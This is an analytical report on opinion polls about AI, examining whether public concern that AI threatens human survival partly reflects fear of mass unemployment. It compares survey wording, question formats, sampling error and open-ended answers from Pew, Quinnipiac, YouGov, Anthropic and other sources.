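# Mass unemployment as what many people mean by AI catastrophe

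## What do polls mean by AI catastrophe and by mass unemployment?

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take jobs, perhaps a great many of them. Large shares of the public also tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Pollsters usually treat these worries as separate topics and publish a figure for each. The public may not separate them so clearly, since a person can fear for humanity's future because of what would happen to a society in which few people earn a living.

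Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey, asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% said they were "very concerned", and 73% were either "very" or "somewhat concerned". Someone who pictured a machine escaping control and killing everyone could have answered "very concerned", and so could someone who pictured a country without jobs, where people couldn't pay rent and struggled to survive. The results can't distinguish between these fears because the interviewers didn't ask respondents what they had in mind.

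### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Extinction is the death of every human being. From here on, an "extinction question" is any poll question asking whether AI could end or threaten the survival of humanity, however loose its wording. In a spring survey of 1,099 American citizens, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. That wording is hard to read as a question about the labour market, but "threaten human survival" is easier to read that way.

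Researchers use a wider term, existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including its control over its own future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction and rejects the idea. One reason is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so extinction as such cannot be what makes an event a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* criticises the part of the definition about lost prospects, tying it to a particular set of beliefs, including that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value and that failing to realise this value would be the catastrophe. Presumably few poll respondents have that in mind. Under the researchers' definition, a decade of mass unemployment would count only if the damage were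 both drastic and permanent.

"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold, so forecasters have to choose one. The organisers of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The tournament also covered nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports separate odds for catastrophe and extinction. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, said 9% and 1%. With both events defined for them, these groups rated catastrophe three to nine times as likely as extinction. If a poll asks about "catastrophe" without defining it, respondents have to choose their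 own thresholds.

Economic collapse means a breakdown of incomes, markets and public finances that leaves many people unable to meet basic needs. It can happen without mass death, and an economy can recover from it. Many people would still call it a catastrophe, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Four meanings of job loss

Pollsters also use "job loss" to mean at least four different things, and the share of people who worry depends heavily on which one pollsters ask about.

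The narrowest meaning is losing one's own job. Three American surveys asked employed people about this within about six weeks in early 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with the same title as the September one, asked whether AI might make the respondent's job obsolete, and 30% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked about losing the job or having hours or salary cut, and 36% were concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre on public affairs, asked about losing the job or having hours reduced, and 41% were worried. The broader questions probably drew more concern because they included shorter hours, a milder harm than obsolescence. Differences in how the surveys found and reached people may also explain part of the spread.

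Widening the question to the household raises the figure again. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% feared AI could put them or someone they live with out of work. That figure can include people who fear only for someone else's job, such as a retired woman who lives with her working son. The State of AI's *The Fear Gap* (2026) reported the result under the headline claim that half of America thinks AI is coming for "their job", although the article later mentions the household.

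Other polls cover the number of jobs in the country. In Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In a YouGov poll, 64% expected a decrease in the total number of jobs, and in a Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected a decrease in job opportunities. None of these questions specifies the size of the decrease, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs in 2046 and someone who expects half of all jobs to vanish would choose the same answer.

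People can also expect AI to worsen the labour market without feeling at risk themselves. In the March Quinnipiac survey, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, while 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, describes the same pattern. Most people did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, but people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it.

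Mass unemployment, by contrast, means joblessness across much of the workforce, lasting for years. Few pollsters ask about it directly. The closest American wording comes from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), a survey for Reuters in which 71% expressed concern about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". That wording specifies the duration but lets respondents decide how many is too many. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 57% of the public chose, as closest to their view, a statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, "leading to widespread unemployment". Asked to suppose that AI did cause widespread job losses, half chose the answer that the economic consequences would be worse than a normal recession because AI would take more jobs before workers could recover. Another 15%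 expected something like a normal recession, painful but temporary.

The Great Depression gives a sense of scale. American unemployment passed 10% in November 1930, peaked at 25.6% in May 1933 and did not drop below 10% again until February 1941, according to the monthly series in FRED's *Unemployment Rate for United States*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* reports that employers outside farming cut 7.6 million jobs, 24.3% of the total, between 1929 and 1933, and that many people were out of work for much longer than a year. Many who kept a job worked fewer hours than they wanted. These figures are later reconstructions, because the federal government began its monthly survey of the labour force only in March 1940, but their order of magnitude is well established.

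The American unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), or about one worker in 23, compared with one in four in 1933. If AI doubled the rate, the result would be a bad recession, but unemployment would still be only about a third of its Depression peak. A respondent who says "fewer jobs" might mean either a recession like that or unemployment on the scale of the Depression.

### How the form of a question shapes the answer

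Most of the figures above come from closed questions, in which the pollster supplies the possible answers. In an open question, respondents answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that open questions take more effort to answer and more people skip them. But the answers are evidence of what was already on people's minds. A closed question about human extinction gets a prompted answer, sometimes from a person who may not have thought about extinction all year. An unprompted answer, in which someone raises extinction when asked what worries them about AI, is better evidence of salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among their concerns.

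The share of people who give no opinion also depends on how a poll is conducted. YouGov's online question about extinction included a "not sure" button, and 18% chose it. In Quinnipiac's September telephone survey, only about 2% gave no rating of their concern. The wordings differ, so the comparison is rough, but Pew Research Center saw something similar when it moved its surveys from the telephone to the web. The trends that shifted most included those for questions where people on the phone could volunteer an answer such as "don't know". Some people who express concern in a telephone poll would probably choose "not sure" online.

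Polls that ask people to rate each harm separately can find high concern about all of them. YouGov listed fifteen possible harms from AI, showed each respondent a random ten, and found at least 65% very or somewhat concerned about every one, from deepfakes to the reinforcement of social biases. Polls that make people choose between harms show which one concerns them more, though the other may still frighten them a good deal. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing harm was more concerning, 52% chose the humans and 33% the agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen. The King's College survey used both formats to ask about jobs. It found that 69% were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, while 57% chose widespread unemployment as the likelier future, so some people evidently worry about it without being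 ready to predict it.

Chance plays a part as well. Pollsters question a sample, and the sample will differ a little from the country by luck alone; this is sampling error. If a share *p* of the population holds a view and the pollster draws *n* people at random, then about 19 samples in 20 will land within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true share. For YouGov's 1,099 respondents and an evenly split question, that comes to 3.0 percentage points. YouGov then weights the answers, counting some people for more and others for less so that the sample matches the country on age, education, past vote and so on. Uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, which is why the company reports a margin of 3.8 points. Subgroups have wider margins. Quinnipiac's March figures carry 3.3 points for all 1,397 adults but 4.3 for the 800 with jobs.

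These margins help in judging change. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend tables, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% eleven months later, which is much too large a rise to be chance. But the formula assumes a random sample, and YouGov recruits from a panel that people choose to join, so its margin also depends on the weighting having corrected for how panel members differ from the public. The margins don't account for wording. Fox News (2026) cautions that the phrasing and order of questions can influence its poll's results, and Dreksler and colleagues likewise find that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling method and timing. When two polls on AI differ by 20 points, wording is a more likely explanation than chance.

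### Concern is not a forecast

Being concerned about an event is different from expecting it. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% can reasonably be very concerned about it, given what is at stake. Someone who considers it likely may rarely think about it.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, a quarter of whom said AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. Overall, 27% called extinction likely, and only 6% put AI in their top two. The title goes further than the data, since a voter may care about extinction and still think that prices or health care matter more in the next election. The results show that polls need to ask separately how likely people think extinction is, how much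 it worries them, and how they rank AI against other issues.

The same caution applies to people who worry about both jobs and humanity, because a poll can show that some people have both worries without showing how they connect them. Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs* reports that in the August 2025 survey for Reuters, 71% of respondents were concerned about permanent job loss and 58% said AI could put the future of humankind at risk. These shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents must have expressed both worries, and as many as 58% could have.

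An argument might connect the two worries. Someone may think that AI will take jobs and that the lost wages will lead to poverty, then unrest, and finally social breakdown. This is the unemployment chain, and a person can follow it while knowing that breakdown and extinction are different. Or the respondent may be blending the two, either by answering a question about extinction with economic collapse in mind or by treating them as one danger. Or the worries may be unrelated.

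To tell these cases apart, pollsters can ask a follow-up question about what the respondent had in mind. Pew Research Center recommends such questions as a check that people understand a question as intended. Pollsters can also run a split-sample experiment, in which one randomly chosen half of the sample gets a wording that rules out the economic reading, and compare the two halves' answers.

Three questions follow. Do people reason from unemployment to disaster, and does that reasoning hold up? Do they blend economic collapse with extinction? And how much does any blending change what the published figures show? The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose a poll finds that 60% of adults are concerned about human survival. If one in five of them were thinking of mass unemployment, 12 of those 60 points would reflect a different fear. If only one in fifty were, the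 correction would be about one point, well within the sampling error.

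## Is job loss the public's biggest worry about AI?

If job loss is the first danger people associate with AI, some may well think of it when a pollster asks about catastrophe. Its rank among people's worries varies by poll. It led by a clear margin in a very large American survey, tied for first in another, and came second or fourth in others. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in how the pollsters asked.

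### The Anthropic survey

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about their hopes and fears about AI. YouGov ran the survey online, using its own panel, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, including people who were only "somewhat worried", so the published shares combine mild and strong worry.

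By that count, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people who lean on AI becoming unable to think for themselves), and 52% about misinformation. No other harm on the list worried a majority. The fewest, 27%, worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, a news report on the survey.

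Chance can't explain an eight-point lead when the national margin of error is 0.6 points. Job loss also came first in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic points out that better-educated people's work already overlaps more with what employers ask AI to do.

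Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the results, and it wrote the list and set the threshold for "worried". It is unclear which way that interest would bias the results. The rogue-AI scenario, which The Decoder says parts of the AI industry love to debate, came last.

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, far more than the 27%. The two questions were asked about ten months apart and differ in almost every respect. Still, we would expect a gap like this if some people who worry about survival are picturing something other than a rogue machine, perhaps unemployment. A checklist may also draw out fewer worries than a direct question does, in which case the gap is little evidence of what anyone had in mind.

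### Expecting fewer jobs

Polls that ask people to predict AI's effect on jobs get higher figures still. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 79% said AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% told Pew the same about the next twenty years.

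Pew found fewer people expecting job losses over twenty years than Gallup found over ten, which seems odd. This is probably partly because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14% did. Another 10% thought AI would make little difference, and 5% expected more jobs. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, about 83% expected fewer jobs, which is close to Gallup's figure.

White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities, at 71% and 73% in the March Quinnipiac University Poll. Polls differ on which generation is most pessimistic. Quinnipiac's most pessimistic group was Generation Z, the youngest adults, at 81%, while Gallup found 75% among adults under 30 and 84% among those aged 45 to 59. But young adults have become more pessimistic. Gallup's figure for the under-30s rose 13 points in a year, and McClain and Park show a rise from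 61% to 73% in two years.

None of these forecasts ranks job loss against other dangers. A poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, comes closer because it covered several goals for government policy. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten of the 2,140 adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the poll, the two goals drew about equal support. Only about half of adults rated promoting innovation as highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

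The same story quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI is job loss, including his own. He also brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", but in the remarks quoted he doesn't say that unemployment would lead to the killing. His remarks show that someone can hold both fears separately, though one driver's views aren't evidence of what the public thinks.

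There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it doesn't establish that job loss is the biggest worry everywhere. The King's College London survey described earlier found that 69% of the British public worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but that figure doesn't show how the worry ranks against other harms. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern about AI in general is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. Job loss was also among the leading fears in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a set of interviews across 159 countries, though everyone interviewed was a Claude user.

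### Polls in which another worry came first

In August 2025 Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults for Reuters how concerned they were about a series of possible effects of AI. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that the most common concern was political chaos caused by rivals of the United States (77%), followed by permanent job loss (71%), uncontrollable consequences (67%), the replacement of in-person relationships (66%) and AI's demand for electricity (61%). With a sample of that size, the six-point gap between the first two is too large to attribute to chance.

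The job item in that poll was unusually severe, specifying permanent unemployment for too many people. It still came second, but 71% is a very large share for an item worded that way, and higher than the 64% who told Anthropic they worried about job loss in general. Harsher wording evidently doesn't necessarily reduce agreement, at least when the format changes too.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which job loss ranked lower still. The organisation Clearer Thinking recruited 403 people in the United States in October 2025 and showed them information about 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned", and the team ranked the concerns by average score. Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, and the elimination of jobs came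 fourth.

Job elimination ranked fourth, below three concerns that scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve. It was the only concern outside the top three whose plausible range of averages overlapped with any of theirs, so it may really be level with one of them. Superintelligence, which the study describes as an AI that far surpasses human abilities and could mean the end of all life on earth, came thirteenth, but its exact position means little because the averages below fourth place were close together.

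Clearer Thinking defined the job item as "the large-scale replacement of human labor by automated AI systems", which is closer to mass unemployment than most pollsters' wording. Inequality had its own item, which came eleventh. Its description starts with people losing their jobs and explains how their wages would flow to the owners of AI companies. If participants had been following the chain from lost jobs to lost income and beyond, one might have expected the two items to score similarly. But they may have found the word "inequality" less alarming, and conservatives did rate that item lower than progressives did, though only modestly.

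The ranking can also change when people may choose only one answer. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 21% chose job loss as their biggest concern, fewer than chose electricity costs. The pollsters had also asked about building data centres nearby and what the centres might add to energy bills, which could have made people more likely to think of electricity.

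### How the list, the scale and the sample move the ranking

Which harm ranks first in a poll depends partly on which harms the pollster lists. Cognitive dependency came second in Anthropic's survey but was not among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns, while a Reuters poll included an item as specific as political chaos caused by foreign rivals. The ranking also depends on how finely the pollster divides a danger. Anthropic listed criminal use, surveillance and terrorism as separate harms, although all three are ways for people to misuse AI. A single item called "people using AI to do harm" would have counted everyone who worried about any of them, and might well have overtaken job loss. "Job loss" is already a broad item that covers both factory workers and lawyers, whether they lose their jobs next year or in the distant future.

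The scale matters because pollsters turn ratings into rankings in different ways. Suppose 100 people rate their worries from 0 to 4. 64 are slightly worried about job loss and score it 1, 40 are extremely worried about scams and score them 4, and all other scores are 0. A pollster who counts everybody scoring above 0 ranks job loss first, by 64% to 40%. A pollster who averages the scores ranks scams first, by 1.6 to 0.64. Anthropic counted people, while Clearer Thinking averaged scores. Both studies could therefore be correct, with job loss the most widespread worry but only the fourth most intense.

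The way a survey collects ratings has a large effect on how much worry it finds. In the spring 2026 YouGov poll described earlier, at least 65% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about each of fifteen harms. Anthropic's respondents also came from a YouGov panel, but they flagged harms before rating them, and most harms worried fewer than half of them. The surveys also used different lists of harms, ran on different dates, and asked about being "concerned" in one case and "worried" in the other, so the format can't explain the whole gap. But a public that was largely relaxed about most harms in December is unlikely to have become concerned about all of them by spring.

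Long lists might also make people worry. Clearer Thinking checked for something like this by asking people about their general concern before and after showing them the 16 descriptions. Travis M. reports that the extra information did not increase their concern.

Clearer Thinking's 403 participants are too few to settle close rankings, and they were probably more familiar with AI than the public, since only one claimed no knowledge of it. That could matter because Anthropic found less worry about job loss among people who use AI at work every day (54%) than among people who don't use it at all (70%). But the daily users were also less worried about cognitive dependency (46%), so job loss kept its eight-point lead. A sample full of AI users would therefore report less worry without necessarily ranking the worries differently. The list and the scoring look like better explanations for job loss's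 fourth place.

### The country's jobs and one's own

Other surveys confirm that far fewer people worry about their own jobs than expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology, not just AI, could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. When Quinnipiac University polls asked employed adults about AI specifically, 24% were concerned in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

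Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) reports that 23% of the 1,000 adults surveyed were concerned about AI taking their job in 2026. This is lower than Quinnipiac's figure only because the sample includes the 28% who answered that they didn't work. Without them, the share is 32%, slightly above Quinnipiac's, even though Verasight asked about a single year.

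The gap exists among workers themselves, so it can't be due to retired people and students. More than 70% of employed people in the March Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, so at least four in ten workers must expect this without being concerned that AI will make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

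People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but feel safe in their own may be thinking wishfully, though both beliefs can be true. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the forecast of fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would be right to feel safe.

Worry about the household falls in between. In the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% were worried about it and 37% were not worried at all. Democrats and Republicans differed more than in Anthropic's survey, with 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried.

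Experience with AI seems to affect people's worry about jobs in general differently from their worry about their own. Anthropic found that people who used AI daily at work were less worried than non-users that AI will displace jobs. But Gallup (2026), drawing on four surveys of American workers from 2023 to early 2026, links frequent use of AI to a greater fear of losing one's own job. Perhaps people who work with AI every day see that it can't yet do most jobs, but also see how much of their own it can do. Whatever the reason, pollsters can't use one worry as a measure of the other.

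In one respect, the gap supports the idea that people fear a social disaster. Workers who feel secure but still worry about the country's jobs are worried about more than their own income. Their concern could be their children's prospects, the state of their town or social breakdown. People also seem to worry about how the gains will be shared. In a May 2026 poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026), 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone.

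But people also worry more about society than about themselves when it comes to AI in general. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Individually, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were the reverse. The pattern is similar for cognitive dependency, since people who fear it are, if anything, less dependent themselves. When Anthropic asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected a significant amount, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Because the gap appears for AI as a whole, it isn't strong evidence that people see unemployment as especially disastrous.

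Workers' expectations about their own jobs also suggest that most don't foresee mass unemployment. In most of Gallup's surveys, only 3% to 4% of workers said it was very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. If most workers expected one in four to be unemployed by the early 2030s, as in 1933, far more of them should think they were likely to lose their own jobs. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that concern about losing one's job to AI grew during 2025, but that workers overall seemed to expect AI to restructure many jobs rather than eliminate human labour on a large scale.

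Some people may still expect a collapse later, in 2040 for example, or expect it to reach other occupations first. Pew's question covers twenty years, so the 71% who expect fewer jobs would include them. They are probably a minority of that group, though no poll cited here separates them from people who expect a modest decline.

### How well "the top worry" holds up

It is fair to say that more Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs than about almost anything else AI might do. Job loss ranks at or near the top whether pollsters list five harms or twenty, and the harm that ranks above it varies from poll to poll. Misinformation, for example, ranked above job loss in one study but was twelve points behind it in another.

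Calling job loss "Americans' greatest fear" would go too far. In Clearer Thinking's small study, which averaged how strongly people felt, three other harms ranked higher, and in the AP-NORC poll, concern about workers was level with concern about human control. All the respondents were also choosing from prewritten lists of harms.

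## What do people name when they are given no list?

Open questions let people answer in their own words. Some cover people's worries about AI, and the answers show whether unemployment comes to mind more readily than the end of humanity. Others cover possible causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI. If many people count economic collapse as a form of extinction, or believe it would lead to extinction, some of them should name it as a cause.

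### Worries about AI

In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 Americans to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew asked 1,515 of these people for their main reason. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, mostly by making people lazy or dependent on it. False or unreliable information came next at 18%, then the difficulty of keeping AI under human control at 17%, and its use for scams, hacking and other bad purposes at 11%. Only 9% mentioned job loss.

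That is a low figure, given how many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone can expect job losses and still think AI will do more damage to people's minds. But people seem much more likely to agree that AI will reduce jobs than to bring it up themselves. The answers about control were split between AI "taking over" (9%), which people mentioned as often as unemployment, and a lack of control over it (8%).

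Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) has an advantage among studies of this kind because Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen households. But Pew didn't ask the question of anyone who rated the risks as medium or low, and 16% of those it did ask gave no answer. People who are only moderately worried about AI might mention jobs more often. The same survey provides slight evidence against that, since only 7% of the 421 people Pew asked why they rated AI's benefits as low mentioned job loss.

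Jobs came up more often in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users talked to a version of Claude that Anthropic had instructed to interview them. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether anyone could develop AI in ways that went against this vision or their values. Claude then classified each interview under every concern the person raised. Unreliability, such as invented facts and citations, came up in 26.7% of interviews, jobs and the economy in 22.3%, and human autonomy in 21.9%. Existential risk came up in 6.7%.

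These shares are larger than Pew's partly because people could say more. They raised 2.3 concerns each on average, so jobs and the economy made up roughly 10% of all concerns raised, and existential risk about 3%. The jobs category was also broader than Pew's, covering inequality, stagnant wages and general harm to the economy.

Anthropic found that concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, and suggests that the issue is therefore more salient than any other. In North America, 24.6% raised this concern and 34.5% were negative about AI, compared with 18.2% and 24.2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Such salience would help explain why people so often pick job loss from checklists. But Claude classified both people's concerns and their overall feelings about AI from the same transcripts, so someone who spoke gloomily about work could easily be counted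 as negative about AI for that reason alone. The regions also differ in wealth and in how far AI has spread.

Most of the worry about work was about the future. Eighteen percent of interviewees discussed economic displacement as a harm, but only 4% had experienced it or seen it happen to someone else.

The interviewees had all found enough value in AI to keep using it, and the interviewer had asked about their hopes first. People who use Claude every day run into its mistakes, which may be why unreliability was the top concern. The study included no one who avoids AI out of fear, so it may well understate existential worries.

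In April 2026, YouGov also used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 American adults what they would want to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Of these, 29% talked about work and the economy and 20% about long-term existential risk, a much narrower gap than Anthropic found. The participants had opted in to chatting with an AI, and YouGov cautions that they don't represent the country.

The conversations ran to as many as twelve questions, and people who raised existential risk returned to it almost six times on average. YouGov's analysis suggests that many of those who raised jobs had little to add beyond saying they were concerned. The follow-up questions gave them a chance to describe how lost jobs could lead to social breakdown, if they had that in mind. One man began to do so, saying that society depends on everyone having a way to sustain themselves, and that replacing jobs with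 AI therefore harms society as a whole. The words YouGov published from him don't mention unrest or collapse.

### AI researchers

AI researchers don't put jobs first either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, most of them at universities and research organisations. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% described malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the impact on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

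O'Donovan and colleagues present that last figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. The figure is low partly because they counted two related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), meaning whether AI will act on human values and remain under human control, and disempowerment (1.0%), the loss of human agency or meaning to automation. Together with existential risk, these total 8.4%, slightly more than jobs, if nobody's answer fell into more than one of the three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that worries about controlling advanced AI were more common than worries about extinction.

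The question also asked for a single worry, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% consider extinction unlikely. The team collected the answers in June and July 2024, and researchers may answer differently now. Fewer than one in twelve of the people it invited took part.

### Where fears of upheaval get counted

In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm, many respondents also described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety (GZERO Media, 2026). The article gives no percentage and lists job displacement, loss of control and misuse together as some of the most common fears, so it doesn't show which is most widespread. But the poll suggests that Americans aren't unusual in bringing up a takeover.

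When people answer in their own words, it can be unclear what they mean. "AI takes control" could describe machines that overpower humanity, or an economy in which software makes the decisions and few people have work. Someone has to assign each answer to a category, and the published examples show how hard that can be. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* illustrates the worry about control with a man in his sixties who thought regulation would come too slowly to soften "the upheaval that AI has the real potential to unleash". Upheaval could easily mean unemployment. YouGov illustrates existential risk with a man who expected AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. Neither man mentions extinction in the words quoted, though the second may have done so elsewhere in his interview.

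Some answers about jobs also sound catastrophic. One of the AI researchers wrote of "massive unemployment" and feared that "this time there may be no way out". O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably use this as their example of a worry about jobs, but it is closer to describing permanent ruin than either of the answers above. Another researcher foresaw society failing, though because of AI's carbon footprint.

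So some fears of economic disaster were probably counted under control or existential risk, and others under jobs. Nobody can tell from the totals how large either group is. But unemployment does not stand out in people's unprompted thoughts about AI. In most of these studies they mentioned it more often than extinction, but it never came first, and in Pew's survey it was level with AI taking over.

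### Causes of human extinction

Asking about extinction directly is a better test of whether people blend it with economic collapse. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, has surveyed Americans five times since December 2022, asking them to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk from AI, while "technology" is too vague to count.

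The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory recruits about 300 people for each survey through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The April 2023 survey had 350 participants, who answered before the Observatory showed them news items about AI.

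With samples of this size, a difference of less than roughly five to seven points between two surveys could easily be due to chance. The rise from 12% to 15% is too small to mean much by itself, but the two latest rises, of nine and ten points, are unlikely to be due to chance. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT may have caused the first increase. Its author thinks that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI may have caused the latest.

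The author also warns against reading much into the 34%. The method is rough, some participants evidently don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. The trend is more informative than the level, if Prolific's users haven't changed much since 2022. They spend a lot of time online and may have heard about AI risk sooner than other people.

The December 2025 survey doesn't show whether participants separate extinction from job loss, mainly because anyone who writes "AI" counts as aware, whatever they imagine AI doing. Most of them probably have in mind machines that escape control, or AI in weapons, but someone who believes that automation will leave billions of people to starve would also write "AI". Otto, who reported the survey, treats extinction and job loss as separate grounds for regulation.

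### Does anyone name economic collapse?

The most useful evidence comes from *British public perception of existential risks*, for which Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They also recruited through Prolific, but they weighted the answers to match the British population on age, education, vote and other characteristics. Unlike the Observatory, they sorted all the answers, not just those about AI. A language model sorted them first, and people checked its work.

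A year earlier, YouGov had asked the British public to pick up to three causes of extinction from a list. Elsey and Moss compare the two sets of results:

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war (2024: also other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
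| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who chose AI from the list was almost twice the share who named it in the open survey, even though people seem to have picked only about two causes each from the list, while most people in the open survey named three. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone suggests it, and that others may think of it but not name it because they worry about looking silly. The first group matters for any closed poll about AI and survival, since they may have no specific idea of how AI would end humanity.

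Elsey and Moss used 18 categories of cause, plus one for other answers and one for gibberish. None of the 18 covers economic collapse, unemployment, poverty or civil unrest, though they include aliens, divine judgement and people having too few children. Elsey and Moss drew up the categories from a pilot study, earlier research and the responses themselves, so if economic collapse had been a common answer, they would surely have given it a category too.

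Nobody has published a count, so this is an inference from the categories. If 2% of the sample, about 29 people, had named economic collapse, Elsey and Moss might have left them under "other". They are very unlikely to have done the same with 10%, about 145 people, which is more than named AI. The true figure is probably a few per cent at most. A count for the United States would be fairly easy to get, since the Existential Risk Observatory invites anyone interested in its data to get in touch.

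Some answers about unrest may also have been counted under related categories. "War and mass violence" could include riots that turn into civil war, and "political" covers complaints about parties and ideologies. Elsey and Moss estimate that 75% of the public would name general war or weapons of mass destruction, but we can't know how many of them imagined an economic crisis coming first.

The question asks for things that would lead to extinction, and people tend to name the last step. Someone who believes that mass unemployment would cause unrest, and that unrest would end in nuclear war, might well write only "nuclear war". Someone who expects a ruined economy to end in famine might likewise write only "famine". The British answers are therefore stronger evidence against the simplest form of blending, where people treat economic collapse as if it were extinction, than against the idea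 that people expect unemployment to lead to extinction through a chain of events.

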